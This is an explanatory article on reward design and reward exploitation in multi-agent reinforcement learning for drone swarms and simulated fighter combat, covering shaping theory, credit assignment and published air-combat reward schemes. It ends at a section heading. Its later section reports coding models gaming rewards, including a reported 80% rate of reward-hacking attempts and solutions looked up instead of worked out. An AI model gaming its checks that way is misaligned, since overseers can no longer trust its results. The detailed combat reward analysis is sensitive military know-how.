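# Reward design and reward exploitation in multi-agent reinforcement learning for drone swarms and air combat

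## How a reward takes the place of mission weights

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in a world, usually a simulated one, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behavior to increase their total. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several programs that act and learn in the same world, which makes it an obvious candidate for teams of drones and groups of fighter aircraft. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, found 3 works from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024.

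In these systems, the reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers, replaces the list of mission weights used in older planning software. In a small invented example, three identical drones wait at a base. There are two targets to hit and one area to watch, and each drone can take one job.

A planner with explicit weights starts from numbers that somebody wrote down. Suppose the commander, the human responsible for the mission, values the first target at 10, the second at 6 and the watched area at 4, and counts every drone lost as −5. One drone hits the first target with probability 0.6, and two drones together hit it with probability 0.84. One drone hits the second target with probability 0.8. A drone sent to the first target fails to return one time in five, a drone sent to the second one time in ten, and the watching drone always comes back. The planner then multiplies, adds and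 compares:

| Assignment | First target | Second target | Area | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone on each job | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | −1.5 | 13.3 |
| Two on the first target, one on the second | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0 | −2.5 | 10.7 |
| Two on the first target, one watching | 8.4 | 0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 10.4 |

The other seven ways of dividing the drones score even lower, so one drone goes to each job. The commander can also calculate that if the first target were worth more than about 20.8, the best assignment would send a second drone there and leave the area unwatched. The commander can see from the weights, too, that destroying the first target is worth as much as losing two drones.

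A trained policy reaches an assignment by choosing an action for each drone from what that drone observes. The policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, and each drone is an agent, meaning something that observes and acts. Given a drone's observations, the network might output "head for the second target". Over many simulated missions, training has adjusted the numbers inside the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The network does not need to list the ten possible assignments and score each for targets, area and losses. Some methods do compute scores. Pierron and Lahire distinguish value-based methods, which estimate how much future reward an action will bring, from policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly. But a value-based estimate is a single number that already combines targets, area and losses.

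The quantity that training pushes up is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the mission from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, also affects the relative weight of mission goals. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for hitting the first target after 100 steps adds only about 3.7 to the return, less than a reward of 4 for watching the area now. The length of a step depends on the simulator. In the simulated air traffic control of *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Mollinga and van Hoof, 2020), the trained controller issued commands every five seconds, so 100 steps would last a little over eight minutes.

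With three drones learning at once, the task becomes a game in the mathematical sense. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) defines such a game by its agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probability that a joint action leads to each new state, what each agent observes, a reward function for each agent, and a common discount factor. The reward functions can be identical, as in a team, or opposed, as in a dogfight. Since the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, there is generally no single best policy, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own. Learning is also less stable than with one agent, because each drone's teammates change their behavior as they learn.

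The most common remedy for that instability is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm uses information that no single drone would have in flight, such as the full state of the world or the actions of all agents. This information often goes into a critic, a second network that estimates how well the team is doing. During the mission, each drone acts on its own observations and the critic is not used.

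### Sparse rewards and shaping

The simplest reward for the three-drone task would be given once, at the end, for targets hit, area watched and drones brought home. Such a sparse reward is easy to write and close to what the commander values, but it provides little information to learn from. An untrained drone that moves almost at random may never reach a target, and then its episodes all score about equally badly. Mollinga and van Hoof describe learning under such rewards as very slow and often intractable. A dense reward is given at many or all steps, for example whenever a drone gets closer to its target. Adding rewards for intermediate progress in this way is called reward shaping.

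Researchers have known since 1998 that an agent can collect rewards without completing its task. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts that the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

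The same problem can arise with a drone that starts 3 km from a target and flies 1 km per step. Reaching the target earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Suppose each step that brings the drone closer also earns a bonus of 1, with no penalty for steps away. Flying straight to the target gives a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 11, or about 12.8. If the drone instead shuttles forever between 3 km and 2 km and never attacks, it collects the bonus on every other step. Its return is then 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50.3, almost four times as much.

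In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of a particular form avoid this trap. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a number attached to every state that expresses how promising the state is, and pays the discounted change in potential from one state s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the drone, let Φ be minus the distance to the target in kilometers, so Φ is −3 at the start and 0 at the target. The step from 3 km to 2 km now gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back gives −0.97. A lap still yields a net reward of about 0.06 after discounting, but laps repeated forever add up to exactly 3. The direct flight also collects exactly 3 in shaping rewards, plus the target reward, which discounting reduces to 9.8. Attacking therefore yields 12.8 in total, compared with 3 for shuttling.

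The two sums agree because they telescope. Along any path, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state and a final term that shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy and cannot change their ranking. Bahrpeyma states the theorem for a discounted single-agent task, where potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. A qualified converse also holds, in that no other bonus on transitions is guaranteed to preserve this set in every possible environment.

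The result holds only if the potential is fixed and bounded and the shaping term uses the learner's discount factor. In episodes that end, the leftover term must also not depend on what the agent did, so designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero. A time limit that stops the simulated drone in mid-air, at a state with nonzero potential, can break the guarantee. The theorem concerns the best possible policies and does not imply that shaping helps or that a neural network will find those policies. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential, which makes no difference in the idealized theory, measurably improved the effect of shaping on deep networks.

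*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the theorem to several agents. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and shaping again shifts all its returns by one constant. Its best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria, however many agents receive shaping rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) contains a separate proof for games in which the agents' interests may partly conflict.

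Most games have more than one equilibrium, and a potential can change which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch, where the reward is 10 if both agents pick the same action and -10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on the risky one. Over 100 repetitions, agents without shaping settled on the better equilibrium, matching, 72% of the time. A potential that favored matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favored mismatches lowered it to 0%, and the agents took the safe branch instead. These agents settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the agents without shaping. Another group received bonuses that were not potential-based, the largest of them for mismatching. Those agents learned to mismatch, which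 is not an equilibrium of the original game.

A commander would regard the choice between a certain 9 and a gamble on 10 as a decision about risk. The gamble is worth taking only if the partners match at least 95% of the time. A later section calculates similar indifference points for published rewards. In this game the shaping term determined the choice, even though terms of its form are harmless according to the theorem.

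Recent methods learn the shaping reward along with the policy, which can bring the circling back. Abboud and Gal trained such a system on simulated multi-agent path-finding. When the agents explored too little, a feedback loop between the policy and the shaping reward reinforced poor, cyclic behavior. More exploration reduced the problem.

### Dividing a team's reward

With three drones, the designer must also decide who receives the reward. Under a team reward, every drone gets the same number. Suppose drones A and B both fly to the first target and drone C flies to the second. Both targets are hit, all three drones return, and no drone watches the area. If the designer has copied the commander's weights into the reward, each drone receives the team's total of 16. Yet if A and B would each have hit the first target alone, either one could have stayed at base without changing the result.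 A shared reward gives an idle agent as much as a busy one, which is known as the free-riding problem. The larger the swarm, the harder it is to infer any one member's contribution from the shared reward. Working out how much each agent contributed is the problem of credit assignment.

Individual rewards prevent free riding, but they can draw all the drones to the same job. If every drone that helps hit the first target receives 10, going there is the best choice for each drone. All three then leave the second target and the area unattended, although one drone on each job could have earned the team 20.

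Difference rewards are an attempt to keep the team's goal and still pay each agent for its own part. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) gives the formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

R is the team reward, s the state and a the joint action. The subtracted term is the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ and the other agents had acted as before. If the default is staying at base, then in the mission just described A and B each receive 16 − 16 = 0, and C receives 16 − 10 = 6. If A had watched the area, the team would have earned 20 and A would have received 20 − 16 = 4. Since the subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, a change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount.

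That holds only if the other agents don't change their actions. A and B each get a reward of 0 for attacking the first target, and each could earn 4 by watching the area instead. If both switch at once, nobody hits the first target and the team's reward falls from 16 to 10.

The method also needs rewards for missions that never took place. Designers can rerun the simulation with the default action, which is slow, or have a centralized critic estimate the reward. The results also depend on which default they choose. With "watch the area" as the default, the same mission would earn A a reward of −4 and C a reward of 2. If the teammates' actions are fixed, changing the default shifts the rewards for all of a drone's options by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but the network learns from different numbers. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous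 Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes the agent altogether and measures how the joint outcome changes. None of these methods changes what R includes, so if the team reward leaves out the area, every drone's share does too.

### What counts as reward exploitation

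A reward function is often only a proxy for what its designers value. Reward exploitation, also known as reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

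J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement on the proxy and is in truth a loss.

Their opening example, a robot that cleans three rooms with one weight per room, applies directly to the three drones. Suppose the designer forgets the area, so that the proxy's weights are 10, 6 and 0 instead of the true 10, 6 and 4, and suppose that a plan either completes a job or leaves it. The omission is then harmless under the definition. The proxy ranks the first target alone above the second target plus the area, by 10 to 6, but the true values are tied at 10. If the true value of the area were 5, the second target plus the area would be worth 11, and the proxy would still rank it lower. Whether an omission is safe therefore depends on the size of the omitted weight.

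Randomized policies make the problem worse. With the area still worth 4, a policy that completes the second target and the area 90% of the time, and both targets the other 10%, has a true value of 10.6 and a proxy value of 7. A policy that always hits only the first target has a value of 10 under both rewards, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

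They acknowledge that the definition behind this severe result is strict. Under it, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. They also cite 2022 experiments by Pan and co-workers, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking the reward only if it does worse on the true reward than a base policy. In a traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true reward depends on commute times, and the base policy is typical human driving.

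A reward can be exploited even when none of its terms is faulty. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the sum of two sensible rewards, one for correct answers and one for an easier quality such as brevity. In most runs the models stopped solving the problems and collected the easy reward, for instance by guessing in a few words. One model solved a 0.220 share of problems at least once in four attempts under the plain sum, and 0.581 when brevity was rewarded only in correct answers. A smaller weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. These figures should not be applied to drones, but the three-drone task also combines an easy reward with a harder one, since watching the area is certain to succeed and hitting the first target is not. A reward's weight influences learning, but the trained policy need not reflect that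 weight in proportion.

Some other failures look the same from outside but need different repairs. In a simulator exploit, for example, drones might do well in training because a programming fault hides them from the simulated radar at one altitude. The behavior earns reward only because the simulation differs from the world, so the repair is a better simulator. With an exploitable reward, the wrong behavior would earn reward even in a perfect simulator. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) mentions a virtual body that used a simulator bug to scoot sideways instead of learning to walk. A simulator exploit and an exploitable reward can occur together, and fixing one leaves the other in place.

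Drones can fail to generalize even when the reward is well designed and the code has no bugs. For example, drones trained only over open country may fly badly among buildings. Their return usually drops along with their performance, whereas under reward exploitation the return stays high while the mission goes wrong. Rogero, however, gives an example of reward hacking in which models trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognize scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans, so by this distinction the case is closer to a failure to generalize.

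Some surprising tactics are legitimate. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of unexpected behavior and separated such discoveries from gamed rewards and broken constraints, though they admit that their categories overlap somewhat. The best-known discovery in their collection is move 37 in the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was so far from what players learn as children that some onlookers suspected an operator's error, and it helped to win the game. Move 37 is easy to judge because winning is the whole aim in Go. The StarCraft units that let enemy shields recover, discussed in a later section, are just as clearly an exploit. A drone team that gives up one member to reveal an enemy's position is harder to classify. It is a good tactic if the commander accepts the loss and an exploit if the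 designers merely forgot to penalize it, but the drones would fly the same paths in either case.

The best recent figures on how common reward exploitation is come from language models that write code. In a September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero reports that the evaluation group METR saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor used a second model to audit 731 runs of the later Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another coding benchmark, and the auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as looked up instead of worked out. Studies disagree on whether more capable models exploit rewards more often. The 80% and 63% rates come from tests that invite cheating to different degrees, and they cannot serve as estimates for a drone swarm.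 In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the model wrote a rationale in 72% of the episodes of reward hacking, which gives investigators text that a network mapping a drone's observations to its next action does not produce.

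## Simulated team air combat in which the rewards were varied

Researchers can test how a reward affects a policy by changing the reward, training again in the same simulation and comparing the results. In an early comparison for air combat from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015), two simulated fighters learned to beat a third. The aim was to give trainee pilots better computer-controlled allies and opponents. The fighters followed scripts of if-then rules, such as "if an enemy is within 80 km, fire a missile", and learning changed how likely each rule was to be included in a script.

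The simplest of the three rewards compared was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second gave winning three quarters of the weight and split the rest equally between the duration of the fight and the use of missiles. The third was based on each missile's probability of hitting, rather than on whether it hit. In this simulation, that probability fell linearly from 1 at launch to 0 after 80 km of flight. If the first missile to arrive had flown 20 km, the aircraft that fired it received 0.75. A second missile that had flown 40 km had a 0.5 probability of hitting, so it was worth half of the remaining 0.25, or 0.125.

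Toubman and colleagues tested each reward in 150 training runs of 100 fights against each of four enemy tactics, and the probability-based reward led to significantly better results than the other two. They had expected this because chance affects whether a shot hits. A win-or-lose reward discourages the behavior that led to a well-judged shot if the shot happens to miss, and encourages the behavior that led to a lucky shot from too far away. In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) calls such rewards unstable. Under the weighted reward, a winning team earned more for missiles it had kept, and a losing team earned more for missiles it had fired.

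Ten years later, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) ran similar comparisons with neural networks and larger teams in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the rewards of simulated fighter aircraft and reported how the fights turned out. They work at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, and at armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency.

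### The aircraft and their rewards

The simulator is two-dimensional, so all aircraft fly at the same constant altitude and only their speed and direction matter. Both aircraft types are derived from the French Rafale fighter. The first reaches 900 knots, turns at up to 5° per second and carries rockets as well as a cannon with a range of 2 km. The second has no rockets, reaches 600 knots and turns at up to 3.5° per second, but its cannon has a range of 4.5 km. An aircraft that crosses the edge of the map counts as destroyed.

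Each type has a fight policy and an escape policy. The fight policy observes the nearest opponent and teammate, then chooses a change of heading, a speed and whether to fire. It learned in two-against-two fights on a map 30 km across, at five levels of difficulty. The opponents first hovered in place, then moved at random, then chased the nearest aircraft by following a script, and in the last two levels used policies from earlier training. They carried twice as many cannon rounds as the learning aircraft.

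Selmonaj and colleagues then trained a higher-level commander policy in three-against-three fights on a 50 km map, keeping the fight and escape policies fixed. The commander policy orders each aircraft to attack the nearest opponent, attack the second nearest, or escape. It decides again after ten steps, or sooner if an aircraft goes down, nears the edge of the map or gets into a good firing position.

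| Event | Fight policy | Escape policy | Commander policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroys an opponent | +1 to +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Opponent destroys the aircraft | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Aircraft destroys a teammate | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Aircraft leaves the area | −5 | −5 | −2 |

The commander policy has no separate penalty for friendly fire, although its orders can send two aircraft after the same opponent and into each other's line of fire. It may still lose 1 point for an aircraft shot down by a teammate, since that penalty is not described as applying only to enemy fire.

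Some of these numbers were not in the conference version, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), which gave the fight policy no penalty for losing its own aircraft. A destroyed aircraft only missed the rewards it might have earned later. A later section calculates how many losses per kill are acceptable under such reward values.

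According to the paper, the −5 for leaving the area is meant to give a negative total to an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then flies off the map (2 + 2 − 5 = −1). But the policies were trained with a discount factor of 0.95. If the aircraft makes both kills at once and crosses the edge five steps later, the penalty shrinks to about 3.9 and the return is slightly positive. Turning back is still the better choice once the aircraft is at the edge, but an attack that will carry it over the edge a few steps later can look worthwhile when it begins.

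The exact reward for a kill is harder to establish. The printed formula is

R = α + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max

α depends on the angle between the opponent's nose and the attacker, and is largest when the attacker is directly behind. c_max is the starting ammunition and c_rem is what remains. The second term grows as the aircraft fires more, although Selmonaj and colleagues write that it encourages combat efficiency. If α runs from 0 to 1, as the angles in the observations do, a kill from directly behind with a tenth of the ammunition used earns 1.1, less than the 1.4 for a kill from the side with nine tenths used. If the second term were the fraction of ammunition left instead, the same kills would earn 1.9 and 0.6.

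The formula also does not match its printed range of 1 to 2, since the sum of two terms between 0 and 1 can be anything from 0 to 2. The 2023 version has the same formula. The instructions for the published code, *hhmarl 2D* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), cover settings for scaling and sharing rewards but not the kill formula. It is therefore unclear whether the aircraft really earned more for firing more or whether the formula contains a mistake.

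Even if the formula is correct as printed, it gives an aircraft no reason to delay a kill so that it can fire more. Suppose the cannon uses one of its 200 rounds per step. An extra round then adds 0.005 to the reward, while delaying a kill by one step reduces its value, which is at least 1, by 5%. Firing freely on the way to the target would still increase the reward, because there is no penalty per shot and the only deterrent is the chance of hitting a teammate.

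### Shared rewards and friendly fire

In the first test, each aircraft received its own reward plus half of its teammate's. Designers share rewards to encourage cooperation, but doing so risks the free riding described earlier. Of the three groups that Selmonaj and colleagues compared, the aircraft with individual rewards performed best in evaluation and those with shared rewards performed worst.

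The paper also compares the two aircraft types. With individual rewards, both averaged about 1 in training. With shared rewards, the rocket-armed type's average rose and the other type's fell. The paper interprets this as a credit assignment problem and suggests that sharing rewards may produce lazy agents.

The drop in the weaker aircraft's average reward is better evidence for this than the rise in the stronger one's. If the averages include the half shared by the teammate, the stronger aircraft's average could have risen without any improvement in its own performance. Suppose it still earned 1 through its own actions, while its teammate's own reward fell to 0.4. The averages would then be 1.2 and 0.9, which is the reported pattern. The weaker aircraft's average fell even though, in that case, it included half of the stronger one's reward. The published code sets the share that teammates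 receive to 0 by default.

The second test changed the penalty for friendly fire. Under the original reward, an aircraft that destroys a teammate loses 2 points and the victim loses none, because the penalty for being destroyed applies only to enemy fire. In the variant, the victim also loses 2 points, which gives aircraft a reason to stay out of their teammates' line of fire.

The aircraft destroyed fewer teammates under the variant. They also destroyed slightly fewer opponents, suffered slightly fewer losses, and drew noticeably more fights. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as greater caution. They kept the original reward, arguing that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance.

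That conclusion depends on the measure of performance. A fight counts as a win if all opponents are destroyed, as a loss if the whole team is destroyed, and as a draw otherwise. A two-against-two fight in which one aircraft destroys both opponents and its own teammate therefore counts as a win. Friendly fire lowers the score only if it prevents the team from winning. A commander who would accept more draws to avoid killing friendly pilots could choose the variant based on the same results.

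### Bonuses for keeping away

The third test varied the reward for the escape policy. The standard reward consists only of penalties, so the best possible return is 0, which an aircraft gets if it survives, stays inside the area and does not harm its teammates. Selmonaj and colleagues tried two additions. With the first, an aircraft earned 0.1 for every step it spent more than 13 km from its opponents and lost 0.1 for every step within 6 km. The second kept these distances but also required a speed above 600 knots for the bonus and below 300 knots for the penalty. As the paper states the conditions, the slower aircraft type could never earn the second bonus, because its top speed is 600 knots.

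Neither bonus helped. Aircraft with the penalties-only reward survived longest in training, and those with either bonus did slightly worse. In evaluation, the bonuses led to more defeats, especially the one that included speed. The researchers watched simulated fights and saw that the faster aircraft left the area more often. They explain that an aircraft can collect so many bonuses that its total reward stays positive even after it is destroyed.

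In a plain sum, this is easy to confirm. An episode at this level lasts up to 300 steps, so the bonuses can add up to 30, or 15 times the penalty for being destroyed. Training, however, maximized the discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless stream of bonuses is worth only

0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2

That equals the penalty for being destroyed immediately. An aircraft that stays beyond 13 km for n steps and is then destroyed has a return of 2 − 4 × 0.95ⁿ, which is positive if n is at least 14. If it then leaves the area instead of being destroyed, its return is 2 − 7 × 0.95ⁿ, which is positive if n is at least 25. The paper's explanation therefore still holds with discounting, although the sums are much smaller.

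However, an aircraft that stays far away always earns more if it survives than if it is destroyed, so a positive total does not by itself make destruction attractive. At long range, the bonus even gives the aircraft more to lose, since destruction also ends any further bonuses.

The bonus does more harm at middle range. An aircraft that is safe at 10 km earns nothing there but could earn up to 2 beyond 13 km. Suppose it can cross 13 km quickly, but with probability p it flies off the map on the way and loses 5. The attempt raises its expected reward if 2(1 − p) > 5p, so the aircraft should accept a risk of up to 2/7, or about 29%. If the danger is enemy fire, which carries a penalty of 2, it should accept up to 50%. Under the penalties-only reward, it would have no reason to accept either risk.

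The size of the map makes such risks likely. If an opponent is in the middle of the 30 km square, the only places more than 13 km away are the four corners and strips along the edges that narrow to 2 km. At 600 knots, turning at 5° per second, the faster type has a turning radius of about 3.5 km. If it heads straight for the edge at that speed, it cannot turn away within a 2 km strip. This may be why adding speed to the bonus led to more exits.

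These results are weak evidence about the effect of smaller bonuses. The 2023 version by Selmonaj and colleagues used the same distances but a bonus of only 0.01 per step. Receiving that bonus at every step forever has a discounted value of 0.2, and the acceptable risk of leaving the area falls to about 4%.

The larger bonus was also used in the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single policy was trained to fight and escape. This policy received penalties, a reward for kills and 0.1 for every step beyond 13 km. It performed much worse than the system with a commander policy. But it could earn up to 2 by staying away, as much as for the best possible kill, and destroying the last opponent would end the episode and stop the bonuses. It also trained directly against scripted opponents, without the easier levels. Its poor results could come from the missing commander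 policy, the reward or the skipped levels.

### An extra reward for the commander policy

The commander policy's rewards for kills, losses and exits are sparse, so Selmonaj and colleagues added a smaller reward for sensible orders. The policy receives 0.1 if it orders an attack on an opponent less than 5 km away and within 15° of the aircraft's heading. It also receives 0.1 if it orders an escape when an opponent within 5 km is pointing at the aircraft and the aircraft is facing away. It receives a penalty of 0.1 if it chooses an opponent that no longer exists.

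They tested this reward in eight setups. In four, the network decides for each aircraft separately, and in the other four it decides for the whole team at once, using all observations. The network considers two or three opponents per aircraft. It either picks the target or only chooses between attack and escape, in which case an attacking aircraft targets the nearest opponent.

| Setup | Wins with extra reward | Wins without | Fight orders with extra reward | Fight orders without |
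|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft, two opponents, picks target | 63.7% | 55.9% | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Each aircraft, two opponents, attack or escape only | 53.5% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| Each aircraft, three opponents, picks target | 48.2% | 47.4% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Each aircraft, three opponents, attack or escape only | 43.3% | 42.7% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Whole team, two opponents, picks target | 59.1% | 60.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
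| Whole team, two opponents, attack or escape only | 53.4% | 54.3% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Whole team, three opponents, picks target | 59.9% | 55.5% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| Whole team, three opponents, attack or escape only | 48.8% | 42.7% | 72.3% | 68.4% |

In the best setup, the extra reward raised the share of wins from 55.9% to 63.7% and lowered the share of losses from 20.2% to 16.2%. In the comparable whole-team setup, wins fell from 60.6% to 59.1%. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that the reward helped when the network decided for each aircraft separately but not when it decided for the whole team. Their figures only partly support this, because both whole-team setups with three opponents improved, by 4.4 and 6.1 percentage points. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated fights, so two equally good policies could easily differ by about four points. The 7.8-point gain in the best setup exceeds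 that margin, but the 1.5-point drop in the comparable whole-team setup could be due to chance.

A reward of this kind could encourage stalling. If an aircraft could hold a good firing position without finishing the fight, and if discounting applies once per decision, the repeated rewards of 0.1 would have a discounted total of up to 2, equal to the reward for two kills. The commander policy has little ability to stall, because it cannot tell an attacking aircraft to hold its fire. The results show no sign of stalling either, since it should produce more draws and the share of draws fell in six of the eight setups.

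The extra reward also changed how often the commander policy ordered a fight. The share of fight orders rose in seven setups, by up to 8.9 percentage points, and fell by 6.3 points in the eighth. The setup had a larger effect. Without the extra reward, all eight commander policies were trained with the same rewards for kills, losses and exits, yet their share of fight orders ranged from 68.4% to 91.2%, so a policy's aggressiveness could not have been predicted from the reward alone. Selmonaj and colleagues also found it hard to explain why some policies preferred distant opponents and others the nearest.

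The paper also reports that aircraft ordered to fight, and therefore using the fight policy, sometimes fled the area where they should have kept fighting, for example when they clearly outnumbered their opponents. It suggests that the cause may be too little training in uneven fights. If so, this would be a failure to generalize rather than reward exploitation.

### The move to three dimensions

In October 2025 the group published a version with realistic flight physics, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025). It simulated F-16 and A-4 aircraft armed only with cannons. The commander policy now chooses among three policies: one maneuvers into position behind an opponent, one attacks and one defends by keeping away.

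Most of the rewards changed as well. The attack policy receives between 1 and 10 for a kill, −5 for a loss or crash, and −1 for flying below 3 km. The commander policy receives between 1 and 5 for a kill and −5 for a loss. Ammunition no longer affects the reward for a kill. Instead, the positioning and defense policies receive −0.5 for each shot, and the attack policy has no penalty for shooting. None of the rewards penalizes friendly fire.

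The kill reward, 4.5 cos(ω) + 5.5, is supposed to be higher for attacks from behind. But the 2D study defines ω as the angle between the attacker's heading and the direction to the opponent. The cannon covers an angle of only 8°, so this ω is small whenever a shot hits. If the definition still applies, practically every kill earns close to 10, regardless of the direction of attack.

For the defense policy, Selmonaj and colleagues replaced the bonus for being far away with a reward for getting farther away:

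r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is the distance to the enemy divided by the size of the map. An aircraft now earns no reward for staying at long range.

This is almost the potential-based shaping of the previous section, but without the discount factor in front of Φ(s′). With the discount factor of 0.995 used here, the formula equals proper shaping plus a bonus of 0.005 × Φ(s′) at every step. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these bonuses is at most the largest possible Φ, which is about 1. The guarantee of proper shaping therefore does not strictly apply, but the total bonus is at most about a fifth of the penalty for a loss. In the 2D test, the bonus could equal that penalty.

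If the 2D policies trained with that simulator's typical step of 0.1 seconds, the new policies give future rewards about the same weight despite their higher discount factor, because a step in the 3D simulator lasts only 0.01 seconds. A reward one second away keeps about 61% of its value in the new version, compared with about 60% in the 2D one. In both, a loss ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of its penalty.

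Under the commander policy, the aircraft won 90% of three-against-three fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights. These figures cannot show whether the new rewards are better, because the group also changed the simulator, the aircraft, the opponents and the training algorithm.

One comparison in the 3D study keeps the rewards constant. Selmonaj and colleagues trained the system with two closely related algorithms, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) and the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). With three aircraft on each side, the SPO version won 90% of fights and the PPO version 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. The SPO commander policy chose to attack 76% of the time, while the PPO commander policy attacked 56% of the time and spent twice as much time maneuvering into position.

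## The AlphaDogfight Trials and later flight tests

Five years before the Swiss group's 3D study, a US contest matched learned policies against a fighter pilot. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020 as a precursor to a larger program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). Eight teams competed, including the defense contractor Lockheed Martin and a small company, Heron Systems. All fights were simulated and involved only two aircraft, so the contest did not test teamwork. But Lockheed Martin published its rewards in unusual detail, and ACE later put learned agents in control of a real F-16.

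### A gun fight without bullets

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around an open-source flight model of the F-16. The Lockheed Martin team, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the scoring rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within 1° of the direction of the attacker's nose. There were no bullets and no trigger. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

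D = (3000 − d) / 2500

so one second on target at 1,000 feet did as much damage as four seconds at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck". A fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

In the final on August 20, 2020, Heron's agent, Falco, beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. The organizers attribute Heron's success to its aggressive and very accurate attacks from the front (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Falco then won all five of its fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

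Lockheed's agent also fought a graduate of that course and, according to Pope and colleagues, won by the same score, 5–0. The two results are easy to confuse, and Pierron and Lahire mention a victory over such a graduate without naming the winning team. Heron won the contest, but the reward design described below is Lockheed's. Heron trained its agent, Falco, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, controls and networks, as its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, explained in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

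### What Lockheed rewarded

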